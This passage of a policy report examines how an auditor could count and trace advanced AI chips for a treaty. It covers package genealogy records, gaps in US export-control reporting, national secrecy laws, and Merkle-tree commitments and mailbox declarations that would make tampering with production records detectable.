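Two public manuals suggest that chip designers often don't provide a way to read the memory's identity. Broadcom's *StrataDNX HBM Configuration and Debugging Guide* (2021), for network chips that use HBM, has sections on reading the temperature, running self-tests and changing the memory's settings, but none on reading its identity. It describes a separate direct-access port for factory tests. In Intel's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM2E) Interface Agilex™ 7 M-Series FPGA IP User Guide* (2024), the registers for monitoring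 the memory controller cover start-up, temperature and error counts. Neither manual is about a leading AI processor, and designers may have private tools that do more. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that a data centre can list the HBM serial numbers in its servers. The firm that tests the finished package is better placed to do so, because it has the designer's test program and could read all eight serial numbers during the test.

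### The record of one package

Here is what the full genealogy record of the invented chip might look like, with the entries that other firms add after assembly:

| Item | Invented value | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Package code | P31-000418 | Packager |
| Processor die A | Lot N7K42, wafer 13, position (5, 4) | Foundry, through the wafer map |
| Processor die B | Lot N7K42, wafer 9, position (2, 7) | Foundry, through the wafer map |
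| HBM stacks 1 to 8 | SK hynix, 2025, week 31, eight serial numbers | Memory maker |
| Interposer | Wafer W0881, position (3, 2) | Packager |
| Package substrate | S20417 | Packager or substrate supplier |
| Final test | Passed on 14 November 2025, bin 2 | Packager or test house |
| Module serial number | M-2207731 | Contract manufacturer or designer |
| Device certificate | C-90514 | Designer |

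An assembled package can still fail its final test, and its record then lists two dies and eight stacks that never became a chip. So the auditor should include only package codes with a final pass in the production figure. Counting codes without checking test results is risky, partly because packagers may assign codes at different points. UTAC typically marks a package after testing but before cutting it from the substrate, while another packager might assign codes before the test, including to packages that later fail.

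A contract manufacturer then solders the package to a circuit board to make a module, which gets its own serial number. A data centre probably uses this number in its inventory and warranty claims. A chip balance counts packages, though, and if a repair shop replaced a faulty package but kept the board, the module's serial number would stay the same. To use the data centre's list, an auditor would need a table that links module numbers to package codes, with an entry for every repair.

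The phrase "device ID" can be ambiguous. AMD's *Versal Adaptive SoC Technical Reference Manual* (2026) lists several ways to identify one of its programmable chips: a 2D code on the package, an identification code that gives only the type of device, and a separate value called Device DNA. The chip can also derive a unique identifier from a physical unclonable function, a circuit that measures tiny manufacturing differences. All chips of one model share the same identification code, so an auditor can't use it to tell them apart.

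The last entry in the invented record is the device certificate, which the designer signs to vouch for a chip's identity. Not every chip has one, and a later section covers its use as proof. It matters to the genealogy record mainly because the designer has to keep a list of the certificates it issues, separate from the packager's list.

### Where the links break

A packager could record HBM stacks by lot rather than individually, noting, for example, that 2,000 stacks from one memory lot went into a lot of 250 packages with eight stacks each. This may be enough to establish a total, but it doesn't show which stack is in which package. If an inspector found one of those stacks in an unregistered chip, the auditor could trace it only to the lot of 250 packages.

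Software is one reason for a packager to track lots instead of individual devices. Porter says that most of the popular MES products would take seconds to process each transaction for every device in a lot, while automated high-volume production needs milliseconds. Siemens' *Single device tracking* (2026) adds that manufacturers of products with several dies need to track each chiplet (one of the smaller dies that make up such a product) as well as the final package. Both sources are selling a solution, so they have a reason to make the standard products look slow. An AI package also costs far more than most chips, which should make a slower or more expensive system easier to justify.

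In other cases the data exist but are hard to find. Aftkhar Aslam, who runs the yield-software firm YieldWerx, told Semiconductor Engineering that the hard part is working out where customers keep their records of lot movements and splits. He mentions the MES, the accounting and planning system, and Excel files. Spreadsheets are the worst of these for an auditor, because anyone with access can usually edit them without leaving much of a trace.

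Even a complete wafer map can lead a machine to the wrong dies, because E142 lets each user choose where the grid starts and which way the axes run. As a hypothetical example, if the foundry numbers its columns from 1 and the packager's machine expects them to start at 0, then without a correction the machine takes each die from one column to the right of the intended one. Such differences evidently occur, since Semiconductor Engineering's *Advanced Packaging Traceability And Root Cause Analysis* says that analysis software has to standardise coordinate systems and test-site maps from different sources.

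In lot N7K42, 960 of the 1,320 dies on the production wafers passed, or 73 per cent. If good and bad dies were scattered at random, 73 per cent of the dies picked by mistake would also be good. Each package needs two good ones:

*0.73 × 0.73 ≈ 0.53*

Nearly half of the packages would fail, or somewhat fewer because bad dies tend to cluster. A packager used to losing 1 to 5 per cent would soon notice. If almost every die on the wafer were good, the same mistake could go unnoticed for much longer.

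The shift wouldn't change the number of finished packages, but the records would link packages to the wrong dies. Die (6, 4) would be in the package recorded as containing die (5, 4). If the die at (7, 4) was faulty, the package recorded as containing (6, 4) would fail its final test, and the records would list die (6, 4) as destroyed. An inspector might later find that die working in a server and suspect that someone had hidden it. The packager can prevent this false alarm by reading the ECIDs during final test and comparing them with the stored links.

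Small error rates also add up. The invented package depends on eleven links, one for each of the ten components and one from the interposer to the substrate. If each link independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of being missing, about 1.1 per cent of packages would have at least one gap, or about 11,000 incomplete records in a year's output of a million packages. Even if none of them affected the total, investigating every one would take up most of a treaty body's time.

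There can also be gaps between different firms' records. Onto Innovation, which sells inspection equipment and software, points out that a chip changes form several times, from wafer to loose die to package to board to server. Each change can break the trace if someone fails to document the incoming and outgoing labels, and the lack of standard data formats makes this worse. Amkor, which has less to gain from saying so, also said the biggest challenge was the lack of agreed protocols for manufacturing data across the supply chain.

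For AI chips, most of this trouble should come from the memory. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Integrating Data From Design, Manufacturing, And The Field*, most chiplets other than HBM are developed in-house or made to a particular specification. TSMC often both fabricates and packages the processor dies, so it can track them within one company, but the HBM stacks come from a memory maker with its own data formats.

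### How complete the tracing is for AI packages

The car industry drove much of the development of unit-level tracing, because recalls are expensive and an American law, the TREAD Act, requires carmakers to report problems with component reliability. UTAC and Amkor wrote their descriptions for automotive customers, so neither description is direct evidence about AI chips. However, Amkor's five-year period for commercial customers implies that it keeps unit-level data for some of them too.

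Semiconductor Engineering places data centres and AI in a "middle ground" for reliability testing and data analysis, behind cars and aerospace but ahead of consumer electronics, where firms are more cautious. Tracing is only one part of that work, but the economics favour it. Patel notes that a fault in the HBM can make the whole package useless, since nobody can replace the memory afterwards. A manufacturer that loses two large processor dies and eight memory stacks to one fault has good reason to find out which machine or material caused it.

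The best evidence comes from TSMC's *Machine Learning for Quality Management*, which calls tracing by lot or wafer insufficient and describes mapping each die back to its position on the original wafer. Every package gets its own 2D code, which brings up what TSMC calls a "product resume" with the process history, machine logs and yields. The code also leads to bin codes and labels for engineering experiments. Those labels could show what happened to the 80 good dies on the two experimental wafers in lot N7K42, because any that TSMC packaged should appear with that label.

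When TSMC (2023) opened its Advanced Backend Fab 6, it said the plant builds a complete production history for each die. The plant can do CoWoS and other kinds of packaging, with a capacity of more than a million wafers a year. This evidence is much more relevant to AI chips than anything from the automotive packagers, and TSMC probably has genealogy records for the processor dies it packages there.

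These are TSMC's descriptions of its own plants, and they leave out details an auditor would want. TSMC doesn't say how long it keeps the records or how many packages have a complete history. It mentions tracing materials but doesn't explain how a stack from SK hynix or Micron enters the record, or whether TSMC stores the stack's own serial number or only its delivery lot. With access to the records, an auditor could measure completeness by taking the packages that passed final test in one month and calculating the share whose records list both processor dies and all eight stacks by individual number.

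## Who can demand the records

An American export rule comes closest to a legal duty to report how many AI chips a factory makes. Lawyers call it the foundry due diligence rule, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, published it as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS can set conditions for factories in Taiwan and South Korea because American export law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology, software or tools, and BIS considers it extremely hard to make advanced AI chips without them.

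BIS wrote the rule to stop Chinese firms from getting AI chips through front companies, as Huawei had done at TSMC. Foundries and packagers must presume that any logic chip (a processor, not memory) made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a restricted data-centre chip. To overcome the presumption, they need an attestation about the chip from a designer, foundry or packager that meets the rule's conditions.

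BIS accepts two groups of designers. "Approved" designers are on a list that BIS and other agencies have vetted. "Authorised" designers aren't on the list, but are headquartered in Taiwan or another place that BIS considers low-risk, have no parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo, and have agreed to give the foundry information about themselves.

### The quarterly reports and their gap

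Section 743.9 of the export regulations requires a foundry that makes advanced AI chips for an authorised designer to report to BIS every quarter. The foundry lists the designer, the products, their model numbers if known, and the quantity sold. It also attaches a vetting form, which covers questions such as whether any party seems to be overpaying. The first report covered 31 January to 30 April 2025 and was due a month later.

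Even for these designers, the reports don't quite give a production figure. BIS doesn't say whether to give the quantity in wafers, dies or packages. For the invented lot N7K42, a foundry could enter 24 wafers or 1,040 good dies, which would make at most 520 two-die packages. The reports also count sales, so they leave out finished but unsold chips. The reporting quarters end in January, April, July and October, so four reports cover February to January rather than a calendar year.

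The much larger problem is that foundries don't have to report on approved designers. BIS's first list of these has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Microsoft, Meta, Tesla and Cerebras. Epoch AI estimates that the first four use most of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, so the reports miss most of the AI chips packaged there. Once BIS approves an authorised designer, a foundry can also stop reporting on it. Memory makers have no equivalent duty, because section 743.9 covers only logic chips.

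The gap makes sense for BIS, which wanted to watch designers it knew little about. But BIS says it may impose reporting requirements on approved designers and packagers if they raise national security or foreign policy concerns, so it could probably extend the reports to Nvidia by changing its own rules, without a new law. BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make these chips, which is also a good reason to start a chip balance with them.

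### What packagers attest

Approved packagers can attest to the "aggregated approximated transistor count" of a finished package. The first list of approved packagers has 24 companies, including TSMC, Samsung and Amkor. BIS worried that a customer could order dies just below a transistor limit and have a packager combine them into something more powerful. For example, two dies with 28 billion transistors each would make a package with 56 billion, above the rule's limit of 30 billion.

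These attestations contain no production totals. The transistor count is the same whether the packager makes a hundred packages or a million.

BIS also understands that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that even with the file it can be hard to judge a chip's performance. So a foundry that wanted to help an auditor might not know which of its products are AI chips, and the auditor would have to ask the designer or the packager.

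In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the American chip industry by revenue, asked BIS to relax several requirements. The association has an interest in lighter rules, but some of its objections would also apply to a chip balance.

If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry may need the packager's attestation before it ships the wafers. No package exists at that point, so the packager can only describe the planned design. A production figure would have to come from records made after the final test.

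The association also says that only the firm that assembles a package can validate its transistor count, not one that only tests chips. Yet BIS's list of approved packagers includes Ardentec, which is mainly a test house. For a chip balance, the auditor would need to be able to question both kinds of firm, because the assembler knows what went into the packages but the test house may be the one that knows how many passed.

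Even the transistor count is ambiguous. Foundries add "dummy" transistors, which do nothing in the finished chip, to keep etching and polishing uniform across the wafer. The rule doesn't specify whether to count them, so two honest firms could report different numbers for the same die. A treaty that counted only chips above some transistor count would need to specify whether dummy transistors are included.

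Finally, the association wants an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. If BIS insisted on some control, the association suggested exempting up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per end user on each shared run (a "shuttle"). Six hundred dies would make 300 two-die packages, few compared with the thousands of chips in a serious violation. But an annual limit would be safer, because the suggested limit applies to each shuttle, and ten shuttles could leave 3,000 packages out of a balance.

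### What is in force now

After 13 April 2026, a designer was to be authorised only if it had applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. Less than a week before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. A designer that applied on the new date would keep its status until 29 June 2027.

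The quarterly reports will probably cover fewer designers over time. Authorised designers will either win approval, which ends the reports on them, or lose their status, after which the foundry needs a licence to ship their advanced AI chips. BIS expected the extra months alone to lead to 20 more approved designers.

For a while it was unclear whether foundries had to follow the rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of worldwide limits on AI chip exports issued at the end of the Biden administration. The foundry rule relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. In an August 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied. To the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed it since it took effect. BIS doesn't seem to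 have published any totals from their reports.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It also creates a new worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorised (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Israeli designers, for example, can't be authorised, so they need approval. The rule also narrows the options for overcoming the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Where it removes those options, a foundry or packager can no longer vouch for the chip itself.

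The summary in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a new monthly report, under section 743.10, for AI chips going to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It mentions no change to section 743.9, so foundries presumably still file their quarterly reports under that section.

| | Quarterly report (743.9) | Monthly report (743.10) |
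|---|---|---|
| Who files it | Foundry | Firm that exports or transfers the chips |
| Chips covered | Advanced chips made for authorised designers | Advanced chips for American-owned companies in the five countries |
| Product | Designer, product name, model number if known | Product name, stock number, processing performance |
| Quantity | Sold in the quarter | In the transaction |
| Destination | Not among the listed product details | Final destination and any further end users |

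The monthly report has the better data, and it appears to apply regardless of who designed the chip, so it should include Nvidia's chips. But it covers shipments, so it would help with the import and export lines of a balance but not with production.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) may also give BIS some information about Nvidia's volumes. It limits a product's shipments to China to half of that product's shipments to American customers, so BIS has to know the American figure to check the limit.

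These rules can force firms to produce documents quickly because so many designers depend on TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC paused several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked their compliance with the November rule. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) says TSMC hasn't confirmed this. But such an export rule doesn't entitle American inspectors to enter a fab in Taiwan and read its MES.

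### The 2021 request

In September 2021, during the worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department also sought data from chipmakers and their customers through a questionnaire, with answers due by 8 November. The department asked chipmakers for annual sales by type of chip, the products with the largest backlogs, the top three customers for each product, and the stock of finished and unfinished goods. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the government had other ways to get the data if firms refused.

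TSMC answered but said it had disclosed no customer-specific data. Samsung and SK hynix reportedly left out confidential customer details as well. This would be a serious omission from a production figure, because a foundry makes each product for a particular customer, and a total that isn't broken down by customer may mix AI chips with phone processors.

In January 2022, the department said it had received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker. It published only aggregate results, the best known being that chip buyers' median stock had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. It didn't force the firms to supply what they had withheld. The questionnaire also asked for stock in days of supply, so even complete answers wouldn't have shown how many chips the firms held.

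The episode suggests that large chipmakers will respond to a request from the US government but will protect their customers' data unless the law compels them to hand it over. The request was also a one-off survey about a shortage, whereas an auditor would need the same data every month, even when there is no shortage.

### European, Taiwanese and Korean law

Unlike the 2021 request, the European Union's Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission require companies to provide information about their production capabilities and capacity once the member states have declared a semiconductor crisis. The Commission can fine companies up to €300,000 for withholding the information or giving misleading answers, but it can request only what it needs to deal with the crisis. Europe also makes few AI chips, and a fine of that size is trivial for a firm like TSMC.

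Most of the records are in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments could demand them without relying on export law. Taiwan's Statistics Act requires firms to answer official surveys truthfully, and the government already surveys factories for its monthly production statistics. It could presumably add questions about AI chips. But the act protects individual firms' answers, so Taiwan would need another legal basis to pass TSMC's figures to a foreign auditor.

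Taiwan's National Security Act could make firms even more cautious. Since 2022, it has set prison terms of five to twelve years for people who steal trade secrets about "national core key technologies" for foreign organisations or disclose them without authorisation. The government's list of these technologies includes chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below. The law is unlikely to cover the number of packages made in a month. It could cover a wafer map, which shows how well a process works, so TSMC's lawyers would probably want written permission before letting an inspector copy one.

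South Korea restricts exports of what it calls "national core technologies", which include advanced memory, and it has interpreted the term broadly. In 2018, the trade ministry decided that reports on workers' exposure to chemicals at Samsung's chip plants contained such technology. Former workers had sought the reports as evidence in claims over illnesses. If safety reports can contain protected technology, SK hynix and Samsung could argue that yield records for HBM do too. They would have a weaker case for withholding a count of finished stacks.

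### Records that nobody can demand

BIS couldn't enforce a requirement for quarterly reports from Chinese foundries. The largest, SMIC, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2020, so it has already lost much of the access to American technology that BIS would usually threaten to cut off. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official permission. The law would apply to records at SMIC and the memory maker CXMT, and probably to those at SK hynix's memory plant in Wuxi.

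An auditor depends on the Chinese government for records of Chinese production. The government can presumably get these records whenever it wants, but would have a reason to share them only if the other side opened its own records in return. Without China's cooperation, the other governments could still calculate what their own factories made, but would have to estimate Chinese production from outside. That might be tolerable while China makes few advanced AI chips, but the error would grow with China's output.

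No government can obtain records that a company has already deleted. American export regulations require companies to keep transaction records for five years, but they don't require a foundry to keep every wafer map. General accounting law may preserve more. Taiwanese firms must keep invoices and other vouchers for at least five years, and account books and financial statements for ten. TSMC's accounts could therefore outlast its test data, so an auditor might be able to find out what a customer paid for wafers in 2020 but not how many good dies were on them.

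### What a treaty would have to add

A treaty would first need to replace the American reports with declarations covering every designer and every stage of production. The table illustrates what firms might declare each month and which of their existing records could support those declarations.

| Firm | Monthly declaration | Supporting records |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafers finished and good dies, by product and customer | Lot histories, wafer maps, invoices |
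| Memory maker | HBM stacks made and shipped, by customer | Test results, stack serial numbers |
| Packager | Dies and stacks received, packages that passed final test | Genealogy records, test results |
| Designer | Orders by product, including those placed by partners | Purchase orders, sales, stock |

The last line matters because a partner may place the order, as Broadcom does for Google. The treaty would also have to define "finished chip" and require declarations of any that stay in a warehouse.

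Inspectors would need a right to see the records behind firms' declarations, because otherwise they would have to take the firms' word. They would also need to be able to choose a lot themselves, trace it through the manufacturing execution system (MES) and question the staff who processed the lot. The treaty should also let them visit undeclared factories. Each member state would need to change any secrecy law that prevents this access and protect cooperating firms from lawsuits by their customers.

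The Chemical Weapons Convention is a working model for this. Governments declare what their chemical plants produce, and international inspectors check some of those plants. Member states must pass laws that make their companies comply. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects the declarations from industry and hosts the inspectors. It would bring this experience and its contacts with foundries to a treaty on AI chips.

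Retention duties need to start before the treaty takes effect. Packagers' records for the first H100s may start to disappear in late 2027, and treaty negotiations could easily run past then. Governments that are serious about a balance could order their firms now to preserve lot histories, test results and genealogy records, without giving anyone access yet. Such an order would cost little beyond storage and would keep open the option of a much better estimate of the opening stock.

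Taiwan might be the hardest member to include. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it isn't a member of the United Nations, and China would object to any treaty that treated it as a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies nuclear safeguards in Taiwan under a 1971 agreement that also includes the United States, even though Taiwan is no longer a member of the agency. A similar arrangement could let inspectors into TSMC's fabs without settling Taiwan's status, provided Beijing accepted the results.

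## Making later changes to the records detectable

An auditor with a legal right to the records would still need to know whether someone had altered them beforehand. Suppose that, two years later, another government accuses the invented country in the first balance of hiding 10,000 of the 60,000 chips it made. The accused country's officials could order the foundry to delete those chips from its lot histories and test files, and the balance would show nothing missing. An employee working for smugglers might do the same on a smaller scale.

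Companies normally rely on access controls, audit logs and backups to prevent later changes to their records. Cankaya argues that these don't stop a determined insider who has database access and the support of a state. A government could change the records even more easily, because it could make the firm change the logs and backups too.

A country with accurate records can't prove that they are accurate if the other side believes someone has already edited them. Cankaya therefore wants TSMC to publish the fingerprint of its archive before any dispute begins.

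### The insider case at TSMC

His example of the threat is a case from August 2025, when Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the theft of secrets about the company's 2-nanometre process. The courts have since decided most of the case. According to *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan* (Bruyas, 2026), the central figure was Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC yield engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron Taiwan, a supplier of chipmaking machines. He asked his old colleagues for confidential data on etching machines to help his new employer win orders.

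Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access rights to the database. From May 2024 to June 2025 he got into TSMC's systems with the account names and passwords of colleagues who didn't know what he was doing. Some of the colleagues opened files on their work laptops, and Chen photographed the screens with his phone, the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) reported in Chinese. TSMC's internal monitoring eventually detected abnormal access, and the company filed a criminal complaint in July 2025. A year later the Supreme Court rejected both men's appeals, making their sentences of ten and six years final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*.

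All of this is evidence of insider access, not of altered production records. In the only deletion Bruyas describes, an executive at Tokyo Electron Taiwan deleted Chen Li-ming's photographs. Chen's motive was also fairly ordinary. AP's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that Chen mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance". A newer case may be closer to the state-backed insider that Cankaya has in mind, since it grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military. But that case also concerns alleged copying of 21 confidential documents, by a former TSMC deputy manager, according to James's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026).

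Cankaya is therefore only inferring that someone who could photograph the files could also have changed them, and many people who can read a production database presumably can't edit it. But the borrowed passwords make the inference more plausible, because an intruder with the password of someone who could edit the database could have edited it too. The audit log would then probably have named the password's owner instead of the intruder.

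### Hashes and Merkle trees

Cankaya's remedy relies on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same result, but nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards or to find two files with the same hash.

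TSMC could hash its whole archive as one file and publish the result. If someone later changed a single bin code, the archive would no longer produce the published hash. But to prove that one chip's record was unchanged, TSMC would have to give an inspector the entire archive to hash again.

A Merkle tree solves this by combining the hashes in pairs. For a list of four chips, A to D, TSMC would:

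1. hash the entry for each chip, which gives four hashes
2. join the hashes of A and B and hash the result, then do the same for C and D
3. join the two new hashes and hash them once more, which gives a single hash called the root

TSMC publishes only the root. To prove later that chip C was on the list, it gives an inspector the entry for C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The inspector hashes the entry for C, joins the result to the hash of D, and hashes the pair. The inspector then joins that hash to the combined hash of A and B and hashes again. If the result matches the published root, C was on the list. The inspector needs only two hashes besides the entry for C, and never sees the entries for the other chips.

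Doubling the list adds only one hash to the proof:

| Chips in the tree | Hashes in the proof | Size at 32 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,500 | 11 | 352 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 10 million | 24 | 768 bytes |

Ten million chips need 24 hashes because ten million lies between 2²³ (about 8.4 million) and 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million).

A proof of this kind shows that a chip is on the list, but an auditor needs the full list to check whether someone has removed chips. The auditor can then rebuild the tree and compare the roots. If even one entry is missing, added or altered, the roots won't match.

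### What TSMC would publish

Cankaya proposes that TSMC build a Merkle tree of its chip IDs and publish the new root each time it adds a batch, without saying how many chips the batch contains. The IDs would stay private, though TSMC could show them to inspectors with security clearance if needed. TSMC doesn't appear to have published such a root.

He says that this would cost "practically nothing", which is true of the computing, since a laptop could build a tree of ten million entries in minutes. Most of the work would be collecting the records from several systems and putting them in a format that never changes. If TSMC moved to new software that wrote dates differently, the same facts would produce different hashes, and an auditor might mistake the mismatch for tampering. TSMC would therefore have to keep an exact copy of the data it originally hashed.

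The packager would also have to keep its copy of the records for as long as anyone might want to check them, because nobody can recover a record from its hash. If it published a root and deleted the data after five years, the auditor would have nothing to check against the 32-byte root. The same would happen if a saboteur destroyed every copy. The auditor would know that the data was gone but not what it had contained, so it would be wise to store encrypted copies in several countries.

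A list of dies doesn't give a production figure, so the foundry should also commit to its wafer maps and lot histories, and the packager should commit to its genealogy records and final test results. If a wafer's count of good dies later changes for a legitimate reason, the foundry could put the correction in the next batch and leave the old entry unchanged, so an auditor could see both and ask about the difference.

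The chip industry has shown some interest in such records for its own purposes. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) summarises a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD, who wants every major step from wafer to distribution to leave a record that nobody can change. He suggests protecting the records with digital signatures or hashes, and using third-party audits. He is concerned about counterfeit and tampered chips, and was describing what firms should do, not what they do now. Pattengale (2023), of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, has a similar goal in *Microelectronics that are continuously verifiable by their users…as inspired by cryptography*. He wants users to be able to verify chips without manufacturers giving up confidential information, but calls this an "audacious vision".

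### Why each entry needs a secret

A hash can't be run backwards, but an outsider can guess what went into it if there are few possibilities. In the invented lot N7K42, each of the 25 wafers has 60 die positions, so anyone who knows the lot number and the layout of the chip ID has only 1,500 candidates to try:

*25 × 60 = 1,500*

When TSMC proves that chip C is on the list, it reveals the hash of another die, D. The recipient can identify D by hashing all 1,500 candidates, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second, and finding the one that matches. If TSMC listed only good dies, a rival that collected enough proofs could start to map which positions on the wafer tend to produce them.

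Keeping the lot number secret would not help much. The five-character lot codes described earlier allow 60,466,176 possible lots and about 91 billion possible dies. A good graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so it could try them all within minutes.

Even the root might reveal information about the records. If a batch contained one full lot, with all 1,500 IDs in order and no test results, the lot number would determine the entire tree. An outsider could calculate the root for every possible lot number and see which one matched. Larger batches are much harder to guess because the outsider would have to guess every lot correctly at once.

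The standard solution is to add a long random number to each die's entry before hashing it. A 32-byte number has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try. TSMC would store the random numbers with the records and reveal one only when it opened that entry to an inspector. For ten million chips, the numbers would take up 320 megabytes. Each entry needs its own number, because if the whole batch shared one, opening the first entry would reveal it, and outsiders could again guess the contents of other entries and check their guesses against the hashes.

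TSMC couldn't use the random number to pass off a different chip as the one it had committed to. To do that, it would have to find another combination of entry and random number with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do.

### What the timing gives away

Random numbers hide what is in a batch, but everyone can still see when TSMC publishes a root. If it published one after every lot, 400 roots in a month would mean at most 10,000 wafers. A sudden gap might reveal a breakdown, and a steady increase could reveal strong sales of a new product to investors before the company announced them.

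TSMC could prevent this by publishing a root on a fixed schedule, such as every midnight, however many lots it had finished that day. On a day without new chips, it could add a dummy entry so that the root still changed.

The interval also determines how long someone has to falsify a record without leaving evidence. An insider would have to act on the day of the entry if roots are published daily, but could have up to three months if they are published quarterly. TSMC would presumably prefer longer intervals and an auditor shorter ones, but if the schedule is fixed and the batch sizes are hidden, daily publication shouldn't reveal much more than quarterly.

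The length of a proof also reveals the approximate size of the batch. If a proof has 24 hashes, the tree probably has between 8.4 million and 16.8 million entries. TSMC could hide this by adding dummy entries to bring every tree to the same size. Each dummy would have to contain a label identifying it as a dummy, so that TSMC couldn't later reclassify real chips as dummies.

### How websites' certificates are logged

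Cankaya notes that Certificate Transparency already uses Merkle trees on a large scale. A web certificate is a file in which a trusted company vouches that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. If that company makes a mistake or hackers break in, an attacker may get a certificate for someone else's site. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs, so wrongly issued ones are visible. It has logged more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013, according to Cankaya, and Google's Chrome browser requires it.

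The logs are useful because other people monitor them. Programs called monitors download new entries and alert website owners to certificates they never requested. Monitors can also request proof that a log's latest tree still contains everything in the previous one. They can compare the roots they have received with each other, because a dishonest log operator might show different trees to different users.

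TSMC could try the same trick by giving one root to the US government and a different one to the Chinese government. This is easy to prevent if TSMC publishes each root in several places it doesn't control, such as newspapers and both governments' archives, because anyone could then check that the copies match.

The other checks are harder to copy because Cankaya wants the entries to stay private, so no outsider could search TSMC's list for suspicious chips. But some firms could check part of the list against what they already know. Nvidia, for example, knows what it ordered, and a packager knows which wafers it received. If TSMC let each customer see the entries for its own products, the customer could complain when something was missing, though a customer involved in the fraud would stay silent.

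Monitors would also have trouble checking that each new tree still contained the old one, because the usual proof requires the sizes of both trees. TSMC could avoid this problem by building a separate tree for each batch and publishing a hash of its root and the last published value. The published values would form a chain, so nobody could replace an old batch without being detected, and TSMC wouldn't have to reveal how many chips each batch contained.

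### The nuclear inspectors' mailbox

Nuclear inspectors have a similar system that also tests whether the records are true. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards Glossary (2022) defines a mailbox declaration as operating data that a plant submits to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time. For example, a nuclear fuel factory might report its receipts, material in process, products and shipments every day. Milojevich, Creasy and Martinson explain in *Enhancing Research Reactor Safeguards Through the Use of Mailbox Declarations* that neither the operator nor the agency can change or remove data once it is in the mailbox. They say research reactors don't use mailboxes yet, and propose that these reactors file daily, weekly or monthly, depending on the risk, to give operators less time to falsify the data.

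*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) describes a system for uranium enrichment plants in which the operator files records before knowing what the inspectors will check. The operator declares each cylinder of uranium in a "mailbox" and holds the cylinder on site for an agreed number of days. Inspectors turn up at random, open the mailbox, and weigh and measure some of the cylinders to see whether the declaration for that day was correct. An operator who lied about a cylinder can't correct the entry when the inspectors arrive.

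If inspectors come less often, the operator has to hold the cylinders for longer. Boyer and colleagues calculated several combinations for a plant of a given size, each meant to give about a 50 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium within a year:

| Random inspections per year | Days each cylinder stays on site |
|---|---|
| 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 |
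| 14 | 14 |
| 18 | 11 |

They thought that 10 to 14 inspections would suit both sides.

A packager of AI chips could use the same method. Every night it would publish a root for the packages that passed final test that day, then hold those packages for two weeks. Inspectors would arrive without warning, take some packages from the shelves, and ask for the entry and proof for each. They would also choose some entries and ask to see the packages. Unlike the nuclear inspectors, they wouldn't need to read the whole declaration, but they would need a separate way to total the hidden entries.

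Holding the chips would be expensive. A packager that made a million packages a year would have about 38,000 of them waiting at any time, worth nearly $1 billion at $25,000 each. But Epoch AI dates production eight to ten weeks before the sale, so some of that wait may already exist. Inspectors might be able to follow the packages to the server factory instead of making the packager keep them.

### Records that were false from the start

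A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed since a certain date, but not that the record was true or complete on that date. If the foundry in the opening example had entered only 50,000 of its 60,000 chips, its root would still match at every later audit. If TSMC published its first root for chips it had made years earlier, the root would not rule out changes made to the records before it was published.

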